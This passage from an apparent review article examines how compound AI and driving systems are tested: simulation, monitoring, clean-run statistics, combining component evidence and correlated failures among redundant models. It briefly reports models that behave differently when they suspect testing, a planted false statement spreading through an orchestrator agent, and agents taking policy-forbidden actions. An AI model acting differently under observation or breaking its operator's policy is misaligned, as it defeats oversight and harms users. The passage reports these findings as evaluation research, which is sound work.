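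### From simulation to limited release

For this reason, Reid and colleagues rely mainly on simulation before release. The agents have the same models, instructions and tools that they will have in use, but their surroundings are artificial. For the invoice pipeline, the company would connect its four models to a simulated inbox and a simulated bank. Simulated suppliers would send reminders when they got no reply, which could expose the double payment. The company would run each simulation repeatedly, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

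The testers should also disrupt the system, for example by making a tool fail, withholding information from one agent, or replacing an agent with one that malfunctions. They can also plant a single wrong figure and measure how much money the company loses as the other agents act on it.

After simulation, the organisation tests the agents in an isolated but realistic environment, then runs a small pilot with extra human oversight, and finally releases the system with monitoring. Each stage exposes more people or money to harm, so the organisation should move on only when the new results agree with the earlier ones. For example, if the pilot produces misunderstandings that never appeared in simulation, the testers need to find out why before continuing.

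Reid and colleagues argue that no single test is good enough, so confidence has to come from several imperfect tests whose results agree. A benchmark may measure the wrong skill, a simulation may omit something important, and an agent's written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Agreement between tests is more convincing when their weaknesses differ. If the same language model judges the results of both a simulation and a pilot, it may miss the same problem twice. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing such a judge with human reviewers, and repeating the comparison whenever the system changes.

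Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, to allow for differences from real use. If the pipeline pays twice for one in 1,000 simulated invoices and the factor is five, the company should plan for one in 200. Choosing the factor takes judgement, and the method does not help with failures that never appeared in simulation, since any multiple of zero is zero. They offer the method as guidance for practitioners and do not report trying it on a working system.

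### Sorting what the monitors find

Monitoring a new system can produce far more warnings than people can read. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting them with an adapted form of failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers normally use that method during design to list the ways a part could fail, rate the consequences and deal with the worst first. Boston and colleagues apply the ratings to warnings from a running system. Serious warnings go to a person, and software tracks the rest. The method only ranks warnings, so someone still has to choose what to monitor.

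They tested it on an agent system that checks companies' accounting documents. The system had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received nothing to compare, so it passed everything. The researchers ran the system 220 times on artificial documents and planted one error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched supplier, in each of 100 runs.

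The monitors produced 10,453 warnings, and the sorting left 243 for people to read. Of those, 220 came from hidden computer files that the simulator had wrongly counted as documents. The other 23 concerned how completely the system had extracted information in particular runs. The researchers had planned to rate severity, probability and exposure, but in the experiment they used only severity, and every warning from a given monitor received the same rating. The sorting therefore depended on how they had ranked the monitors beforehand.

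None of the monitors could distinguish the runs with planted errors from those without, but they did point to the defect in how the system read documents. One monitor gave about 46 warnings in every run because the system misread the same kinds of documents each time. Boston and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor early and repair the connections between parts before looking for mistakes in individual tasks. That advice seems sound, but they tested only the early monitoring.

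The document-comparison component also shows that a clean record can be worthless, since it passed 220 sets of documents but had no way to fail any of them.

### Three million clean runs

Even when a test can reveal harm, engineers need a great many clean runs to show that the harm is rare. Suppose that each run has the same probability p of causing harm and that the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit on p, engineers look for the value at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

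(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the harm rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs, and a single harmful run raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs.

The same calculation is well known from driving. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) found that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

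That figure assumes a perfect record. The requirement is much higher if the cars have some crashes and the testers want to measure the rate or show an improvement:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
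| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Testing is much more practical for common harms, since the same fleet could drive 1.6 million miles in about a month.

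Software agents are easier to test than cars because developers can run thousands of copies at once. In the experiments by He and colleagues, an airline task cost 32 cents without a guard, so three million such tasks would cost about $960,000, which a large developer could afford.

Finding three million suitable tasks would be harder, because the calculation requires independent runs that resemble a random sample of real work. Repeating 200 tasks 15,000 times each would show how often the agent fails at those tasks, but would reveal little about how often it would fail at new customer requests.

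Testing also depends on recognising harm. If a language-model judge catches only half of the harmful runs, a clean record supports a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n, and the developer needs six million runs. An organisation should apply Reid and colleagues' safety factor to the limit, not to the observed rate of zero. With 1,000 clean simulated invoices and a factor of five, the company could claim only that its rate of double payments is below about 1.5%.

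### What a clean record assumes

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. When a supplier replaces the model behind the reader, the company's earlier runs tested a pipeline that no longer exists. Those runs are still useful evidence if the new reader behaves much like the old one, but the company has to show that it does. Reid and colleagues want every updated agent retested. They consider an agent with even a reworded instruction or an extra tool to be, in effect, a different agent.

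Testing the updated agent alone is not enough in a compound system. A new reader might make fewer mistakes but write dates in another format, which could cause errors in an unchanged orchestrator. If the company processes 5,000 invoices a month and one of its four models changes every three months, it never collects more than 15,000 runs on the same system. Even if none of those runs caused harm, the company could conclude only that the harm rate is below one in 5,000.

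According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), recent models often suspect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in real use. Car makers, by contrast, can assume that a driving stack does not drive more carefully because it is on a test track.

### Getting more from fewer runs

Defenders of testing can partly address the large number of runs required by testing rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use. This technique is called importance sampling. To correct for the oversampling, testers multiply each harmful result by the situation's frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the test, then average over all the runs.

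Suppose that one invoice in 1,000 is a reminder with a new invoice number. If the company tests 3,000 of these reminders and none causes a double payment, the rate of double payments among reminders is below about one in 1,000. Since only one invoice in 1,000 is such a reminder, they cause a double payment less than about once in a million invoices. Testing invoices chosen at random would take about three million runs to establish the same limit.

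Testers can use fewer runs this way only if they know which situations are dangerous and how common they are. Those 3,000 runs provide no evidence about the other 999 invoices in every 1,000, where something else might cause a double payment. Searches like those on Apollo and lists of failures compiled from records of real agents can identify more situations to sample, but testers cannot deliberately sample what ISO 21448 calls unknown hazardous scenarios. A search alone also cannot establish the harm rate. Apollo's one violation in 12 scenarios measures how well the search finds violations, and Apollo would have far fewer violations in ordinary traffic.

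Another answer is to accept some uncertainty at release and limit the damage that errors can do. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence accumulates. The invoice company could begin by having the pipeline propose payments while staff continue to make them. After 3,000 invoices without a wrong proposal, it could let the pipeline pay the next 3,000 invoices of up to £500 each. At an error rate of one in 1,000, it should expect no more than about three wrong payments, which would cost at most £1,500.

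Reid and colleagues warn, however, that the extra human oversight in a pilot may hide poor coordination between agents. In the invoice example, staff who pay suppliers on time would prevent the reminders that lead to double payments, so the problem might appear only once the pipeline ran without them.

Monitoring after release therefore has to continue the test. It covers real invoices in their real proportions, and it avoids the problem of a model that behaves well only in artificial tests. The company can stop payments when the error rate rises and go back to an earlier stage after a major update. This works for wrong payments, which the company can find in its accounts and for which it can often recover the money. It works much less well for harm that takes years to appear or cannot be undone.

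## Whether evidence about each model adds up

A company that replaces the reader model in its invoice pipeline would like to test only the new model and keep its evidence about the other three. A car maker would like to rely on a supplier's test report for a detector instead of testing the whole car again. Both need a rule for turning results on separate models into a claim about the whole system.

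For fully specified software, the rate of harm can't exceed the sum of the parts' error rates. This rule applies when engineers can say which outputs of each part are correct for any input, and can show that the system does no harm when every part is correct. Harm then requires at least one part to be incorrect. If the reader is wrong on 2 invoices in 10,000, the orchestrator on 3 and the payment agent on 1, the company makes a wrong payment on at most 6 invoices in 10,000. The parts don't have to fail independently, because errors that fall on the same invoice only reduce the number of wrong payments.

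The tax program that Kästner and colleagues describe fits this rule. Repairing the income module may expose an existing mistake in the deductions module that the old error had hidden.

Learned components undermine both assumptions. Nobody can specify the correct outputs for every input, and the double payment happened even though every part worked correctly. Physical surroundings can also connect parts that share no interface. In an example from Kästner and colleagues, a smart home's heater, ceiling fan and windows affect one another through the air in the room. To specify exactly how the heater changes the temperature, an engineer would need to know the room's layout and what the other devices were doing.

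### A corrected detector and a worse caption

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions images. A detector lists words for what it finds in the picture, each with a score. A statistical language model uses those words, but not the picture, to generate 500 likely sentences. A ranker then compares the sentences with the picture and picks one.

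Given a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector listed a computer that wasn't there, and the language model's caption described a teddy bear sitting on a computer. The researchers corrected the list, and the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, although the picture had no person in it. The language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability, so it added a person. The first caption had probably left out the glasses because the detector originally gave them a low score.

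To measure how much each component mattered, the researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one component at a time for 1,000 images. They then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had workers rate the captions. Before any corrections, 57.8% of the images had a satisfactory caption. Correcting the detector improved the system by 18%, the language model by 3%, and the ranker by 27%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker.

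Corrections therefore helped on average, although some made captions worse. The average may be all that matters for captioning. In a car, a correction that prevents ten crashes and causes a new kind of crash may still be worth making, but the old safety case does not cover the new kind.

This method measures the value of a better component by running it inside the whole system, so it is a form of system testing. It also requires people to read and correct what one component sends to the next. They can do this with a list of words, but not with the long lists of numbers that jointly trained networks exchange.

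### Better by its own measure

In the captioning experiment, the later models stayed the same when the detector's output changed. Developers could retrain them on the corrected lists, but *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that retraining is not always enough. The paper defines a self-defeating improvement as a change that raises one model's score on its own test but lowers the score of at least one later model, even after developers retrain the later models on the new outputs.

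To explain how this can happen, they consider an upstream model that feeds a downstream one. They compare the downstream model's expected error with the lowest error that any model could achieve, and split the difference into three terms:

extra error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

| Term | What it measures | How a better upstream model can increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream error | The error that would remain if the downstream model made the best possible use of the upstream model's output | A model gets better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same output, so the next model can't tell the breeds apart |
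| Approximation error | The error added because the downstream model can learn only certain kinds of rule | The downstream model can separate two groups only with a straight line, and the more accurate outputs need a curve |
| Estimation error | The error added because the downstream model learns from limited data | The best rule becomes more complicated, and a handful of training examples is no longer enough to find it |

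The upstream model's own test measures none of these terms, which is why its score can improve while the system gets worse.

Two upstream models can also make errors that cancel each other out. In an invented example, a car is about to merge between a lorry and a van. One model estimates the distance to the lorry, another estimates the distance to the van, and the planner subtracts one from the other to find the gap. Camera shake makes both distances too long or too short by the same amount, so the gap is still correct. Developers then change the lorry model so that shaking no longer affects it. Its distances are now exact, but the gap is wrong by the whole of the van model's error. Retraining the planner can't fix this because neither input contains information about how far the camera has moved.

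Wu and colleagues illustrate the point with two classifiers that make mistakes on different inputs. A third model learns to use the pattern of mistakes and makes perfect predictions. When one classifier stops making mistakes, the third model loses information it needs and starts to make mistakes.

### A depth model that made detection worse

They also found self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. A model takes images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates how far each point in the scene shifts between the left and right images. This shift is called disparity. Ordinary code converts disparity into depth and builds a 3D point cloud, which other models search for cars and pedestrians.

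The original model had learned to minimise errors in depth. The researchers replaced it with one that had learned to minimise errors in disparity. Their test measured disparity, and the average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the car and pedestrian detectors, using two designs for each. The table shows average precision for three-dimensional boxes, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

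| What the detector looks for, and its design | Original depth model | "Improved" depth model | True depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth hardly changed, but the same detector's score on a view from above fell from 50.49 to 48.29.

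Geometry helps explain the result for cars. Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so a small error in disparity causes an error in depth that grows with the square of the distance and is 16 times as large at 40 m as at 10 m. The new model's disparity error fell from about 1.3 to 1.2 within 20 m, but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond 20 m. Most of the cars were fairly far away, so Wu and colleagues infer that the upstream error increased.

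The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 m, where the new depth model was better, so something else had to explain the result. The detector had been trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the researchers suspected that the noisier images of distant people made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. Their explanation was supported when they trained the detector only on people within 20 m and the new depth model did better with both designs, scoring 34.20 to the original's 30.53 with Point-RCNN and 46.14 to 44.10 with the other. But Point-RCNN had scored 34.42 with the original depth model and original training, so a developer using that design would have gained nothing from either change.

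The tables give no margins of error, and the drops of about one point for cars could partly be due to chance. The drop of nearly seven points for pedestrians is harder to explain that way.

Using the true depths raised every score by 19 to 28 points, so more accurate depth can help a great deal. But the average disparity error didn't measure how useful the depths were to the detectors. An engineer who worked backwards from the car detector, as MoSAFE does from a crash, would have set a limit on depth errors at the distances where cars usually are.

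### Simulating a detector's errors

Another option is to describe a model's errors in enough detail to reproduce them. A perception error model does this for everything in a car that senses and interprets the scene. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, write it as

PEM(W) = W + ε

where W is the actual state of the world and ε is the error. A simulator already knows where every vehicle is. It adds errors like those of the real detector and gives the result to the planner, which saves it from having to generate realistic camera images.

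Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted such models to recorded driving data and used them to test Apollo with cameras, with lidar and with both. The tests exposed limitations in the usual scores for perception. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) had also reviewed those scores and found them a limited guide to driving decisions.

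One reason is timing. A detection rate doesn't show whether misses come one at a time or in long runs, as in Hawkins's traffic-sign example. An error model can include how often the detector loses a car and how quickly it finds the car again, so simulations can reveal differences between two detectors with the same detection rate.

Yan and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the whole control loop without running every scenario. They describe missed detections as a Markov chain, in which the chance of detecting a vehicle at the next step depends only on whether it is detected now. They add random noise to the measurements and assume that the car responds linearly to its controls. Under a stated mathematical condition, the average squared deviation from the desired position and speed stays below a fixed limit in the long run. They apply the result to a cruise control that follows the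 car ahead.

The proof depends heavily on those assumptions. In a real car, a detector that loses a lorry in fog may not find it again until the fog clears, so its chance of recovery is not constant. A limit on the average error also allows large individual errors. If the average squared error in the distance to the car ahead is at most 1 square metre, the chance of being at least 5 m off at any given moment could still be as high as 1 in 25.

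Error models let engineers reuse evidence about a detector when they change the planner, but only in conditions like those in which they collected the evidence. A planner that follows other cars more closely changes the images the camera records, and therefore which errors the detector makes.

### Passing uncertainty to the next model

A model can also pass its uncertainty to the next model. A detector might give an object a 60% probability of being a cyclist and a 40% probability of being a pedestrian, so that the predictor can allow for both. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects a car's driving.

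They compared HAICU, a predictor that can take in these class probabilities, with Trajectron++, which has nearly the same design but cannot. Each predictor gives several possible futures for every vehicle, with a spread around each. The planner keeps the car out of the area where another vehicle is likely to be, so a wider spread means a larger area to avoid. A simple baseline assumes that everyone keeps the same speed and direction.

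The researchers ran all three in nuPlan, a simulator in which other road users react to the car. These are the results when the predictors looked 8 seconds ahead:

| Predictor | Average position error (lower is better) | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | Driving score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 4.71 m | 3.29 | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 5.70 m | 1.95 | 0.79 |
| Constant speed | 3.87 m | 1,720 | 0.72 |

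Negative log-likelihood penalises a predictor for giving a low probability to what happened. HAICU had the worst position errors, but the planner drove best with its predictions. Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the predicted probabilities matters more for this planner than the accuracy of the predicted positions.

That is a reasonable reading of the two learned predictors, but the baseline doesn't fit it. The baseline's probabilities were by far the worst, yet it led to better driving than Trajectron++ did. Neither prediction score ranks all three systems in order of driving performance.

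The experiment is also weaker evidence for passing on uncertainty than the paper's title suggests. nuPlan doesn't supply class probabilities, so HAICU ran without the information it was designed to use. Its advantage must have come from some other effect of its design or training.

Another test measured how much the planner depends on the variance the predictor reports. Dividing the variance of HAICU's predictions by three changed the driving score from 0.73 to 0.77, which is within the margin of error. Multiplying it by five lowered the score to 0.64. With Trajectron++, no setting scored above 0.58. A supplier who reports only position errors would therefore omit the variance, which affects how the car drives.

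The same idea could help the invoice pipeline. If the reader gave a score for how closely a supplier's name matched the register, ordinary code could hold any payment with a low score, including the one to Harlow Metals (Leeds) Ltd. The company would first have to check that low scores correlate with wrong matches.

### Rules for combining safety scores

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao (2026) proposes rules for combining such evidence automatically. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record, which Zhao calls a formal safety assertion. The record identifies the exact version of the model or data and states the property tested, the measure, the value, the conditions and the evidence. When developers change or combine parts, software calculates new values from the old ones and blocks the release if the new values violate a stated policy.

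In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions from a collection of 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95. The developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80. The software takes a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

This is correct for the collection if the developers measured accuracy the same way for both sets, but it doesn't give the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. If half of the questions are about the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents used for the answers is only 0.875, and the chatbot may also misread them.

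Another "conservative" rule gives two models that vote the lower of their scores for resisting attacks, so models scoring 0.8 and 0.6 get 0.6 as a pair. But if the system works only when both models are right, its score could be as low as 0.4, because the first model might fail on 20% of inputs and the second on a different 40%. Whether 0.6 is cautious depends on how the system treats a disagreement and on how often both models fail together.

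A third rule makes one claim depend on others. The claim that the chatbot is truthful is valid only if the developers have verified the accuracy of its documents and the quality of its search. In Zhao's formula, these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a chatbot can find an accurate, relevant document and still give a false answer. However, the sample release policy accepts the chatbot as truthful once the software has checked these conditions.

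Zhao presents the chatbot as an illustration and doesn't compare the calculated scores with measurements of a working system. The framework seems more useful for keeping records than for predicting safety. It links each result to an exact version, so when a part changes, the software can find every later result that depended on it and mark those for retesting. The calculated scores are only as reliable as the reasons for choosing each rule, and someone has to supply those reasons for each system.

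### The same models in five arrangements

Agents give a more direct test of whether results on separate parts add up, because developers can connect the same model in different ways. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They kept the tools, instructions and computing budgets the same and compared five arrangements:

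- **Single:** one agent does the whole task.
- **Independent:** several agents work alone, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another.

On financial analysis, the centralised arrangement raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, the independent arrangement lowered the rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Agents can study a company's news and its official filings separately, but each step in making an object in Minecraft depends on the one before. Averaged over all the results, using several agents lowered performance by 0.3%.

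A single agent's score is therefore little help in predicting how a team of the same agents will do. Kim and colleagues tried to predict the results with a formula based on the model's general ability, the single agent's score, the number of tools and agents, and measurements of how each arrangement works. In cross-validation, the formula explained about 37% of the variation in success. It was better at predicting which arrangement would do best, and was right for 87% of the held-out combinations.

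They then tried three newer models on web research tasks. The formula predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three, with a success rate of 56%. The hybrid's actual rates were between 39% and 44%, and another arrangement did better for each model. Even the effect of having agents work independently depended on the model. It lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 35% but raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 40%.

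Small differences in such tests can also arise by chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare any gain from coordination with how much the same system's results vary from run to run. Two of Kim and colleagues' task sets had only 20 tasks, so each success rate measured on them could be off by about 20 percentage points.

### What the factor of 17.2 measures

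This study's best-known figures are its "error amplification" factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones. They look like failure rates, so a safety engineer might conclude that independent agents fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent, and that an orchestrator reduces this to 4.4 times.

Kim and colleagues define two factors. The task-level factor is the failure rate of the team divided by that of a single agent. The trace-level factor measures how much extra computing work comes from coordination failures between agents, which they estimate from the tokens (small pieces of text) in the agents' logs. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, with 95% confidence intervals of 14.3 to 20.1 and 3.8 to 5.0. The researchers use one value per arrangement for all six sets of tasks.

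The table puts them beside the task-level ratios, calculated here from the average success rates:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate compared with a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues report a task-level range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above these averages. On either calculation, independent agents failed perhaps a fifth more often than a single agent, and centralised agents failed about as often as a single agent.

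The larger factors can't be ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time, and 17.2 times that is more than 900%. Yet *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) defines error amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities and then cites 17.2 and 4.4 as examples. Its own assumptions rule this out. If each of n agents has an independent probability p of making an error, and one error is enough to spoil the result, the ratio is

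(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ÷ p

which is never more than n. Kim and colleagues' standard independent team had three agents, so the ratio could be at most 3. The software news site InfoQ (2026) likewise reported that independent agents can amplify errors about 17 times, without explaining what the number measures.

The original paper makes this mistake easy to make, because it also describes the factor as individual errors passing unchecked into the final answer. The trace-level factor is hard to interpret even by its stated definition. Independent agents have the highest value, although they don't coordinate and the paper's count of error types includes no coordination failures among them. The factor also had no significant effect of its own in the formula for predicting success.

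The same study has better evidence that checking helps. Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% when agents or an orchestrator checked the work, but rose by 4.6% when agents worked independently. But an orchestrator can also spread errors. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted a false statement in one agent's instructions. Once a central agent accepted the statement, it passed it on to all the workers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests that corrupted messages between agents. Hierarchical teams completed only about 3% of their tasks, compared with 53% for teams that had alternative paths for the information.

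Success rates also leave out some harms. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) examined runs on airline tasks that a benchmark would count as successes. In 6.5% of the single-agent runs and 5.1% of the multi-agent runs, a judge found an action or offer that the airline's policy forbids.

### Evidence that survives assembly

The evidence that transfers best is a guarantee that covers every input a part could receive, such as the bank tool's block on payments to anyone outside the register. But two guarantees may not combine into one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the protection CaMeL gives a single agent does not carry over when that agent calls another as a tool. Developers who combine two protected agents need a new argument that the connection between them is safe.

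A measured error rate can also support a claim about the whole system, under three conditions. The measure has to count the errors that affect the next part, which the average disparity error did not. The test inputs have to resemble what the part will receive in the assembled system. And engineers need a separate argument that the system is safe whenever every part stays within its limits. Without that argument, engineers who add up error rates will miss failures like the double payment, in which no part made an error. Testing one model cannot supply the argument, but hazard analysis can help.

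The company with a new reader can therefore keep its proof about the bank tool. It should rerun old invoices through the new reader and test the orchestrator and checker on the resulting records, because the earlier tests used the old reader's records. It also needs to run the whole pipeline on some invoices, including cases such as reminders and unregistered suppliers. The new reader's benchmark score can help the company decide whether the model is worth trying, but the company can't derive a limit on wrong payments from it.

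## Whether several models fail independently

The company could add two more checkers like the one it has instead of looking for a better one. A wrong payment would then go out only if all three missed the problem. Suppose each checker misses 5% of wrong invoices. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a given wrong invoice is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. That is a large improvement over a single checker, but it depends entirely on the misses being independent.

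In a fault tree, the three misses meet at an AND gate, which marks an event that needs all of its causes at once. Engineers multiply the probabilities at an AND gate and add them at an OR gate, where one cause is enough. If the causes are linked, adding still won't understate the risk, but multiplying can. The chance that two checkers both miss an invoice is the chance that the first misses it times the chance that the second misses it given that the first did. If both tend to miss the same invoices, that second probability may be far above 5%.

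Under ISO 26262, engineers may divide a safety requirement between redundant parts, and build each part to a lower ASIL, only if the parts are sufficiently independent. The same condition applies to a monitor and the component it guards. Otherwise, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, each part inherits the original level. Engineers look for links between the parts through dependent-failure analysis. The glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines dependent failures as those whose probability of occurring together is not the product of their separate probabilities. They include common-cause failures, which Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes as failures of several parts from one event or root cause, and cascading failures, in which one part's failure makes others fail. For example, a cloud service outage could stop all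 three checkers, which would be a common-cause failure, or the second checker could approve a payment because it had read the first one's mistaken approval, which would be a cascading failure.

### A tenth of the misses

The usual way to put a number on common causes is the beta factor. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics in general. The model splits each part's failure rate into independent failures and common-cause events that bring down the whole group. Beta (β) is the common-cause share. If each checker misses an invoice with probability p, then

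P(all three miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

If a tenth of the misses share a cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the second is only about 0.0001. All three checkers then miss about 1 wrong invoice in 200, 40 times the rate under independence. A fourth checker would shrink only the second term, so the company would pay for it and still miss about 1 in 200. Even if only 1 in 400 misses shared a cause (β = 0.0025), the rate would be double that under independence.

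A common-cause failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor that exposes several parts to it. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which applies a similar model to software in nuclear power stations, describes methods that estimate β from qualitative features of a design. The three checkers could have many coupling factors, including the same underlying model, overlapping training data, the same instructions and the same record from the reader. The effect of each factor is hard to guess, so the best evidence comes from counting how often such systems fail together.

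### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers hoped that versions of a program written by separate people would fail independently, so that a majority vote on their outputs would correct individual errors. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work among themselves, and accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests.

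They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened about 126 times if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Four of the programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these errors, and the shared failures they examined involved programs from both universities. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers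 were surprisingly similar.

They cautioned that their result applied to one small program and might not extend to others. They also noted that unique mistakes may be easier to catch in testing, which would leave a larger share of shared ones behind. The same could be true of a company's checkers that have passed their tests.

### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

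Using models from different companies made their mistakes less alike, but the size of the effect differed between the two leaderboards. On the larger one, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On the smaller one, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a larger effect there, with agreement rising by about 5.5 points for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. On both leaderboards, the most accurate models made the most similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

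Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that is zero when two models agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. They also tested models as judges of other models' answers, which is close to what the company's checker does. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

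Neither study reports how often both models are wrong on the same input, which is the number needed to assess an AND gate. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. A checker that either approves or holds a payment can miss a wrong invoice only by approving it, so what matters is whether the checkers miss the same invoices.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which language models fail together from their ordinary writing. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models, then compressed the answers of each pair of models together. Compression software stores repeated patterns only once, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They also repeated the exercise on scrambled text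 and subtracted the result, to remove similarity that came only from which characters the models used.

They then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose writing differed most had about half as much shared failure above chance as pairs whose writing differed least (0.086 against 0.167 on the study's scale). Differences in the meaning of the answers showed no such pattern. But once the researchers controlled for ability and meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was only −0.216, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. They also did not test whether a team chosen this way fails less often. The method could help a company shortlist models, but it cannot provide a value for β.

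### Three copies and fifteen different models

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured joint failure directly. They used Hanabi, a card game in which teammates help each other with hints, and gave each player one of two secret conventions for what a hint means. Language models read a record of the opening rounds of 250 games and had to infer each player's convention. Three teammates observe each player, so the researchers counted how often all three would be wrong. These are the results for players who had received a hint, and about whom there was therefore some evidence:

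| Team of three observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Equivalent number of independent observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

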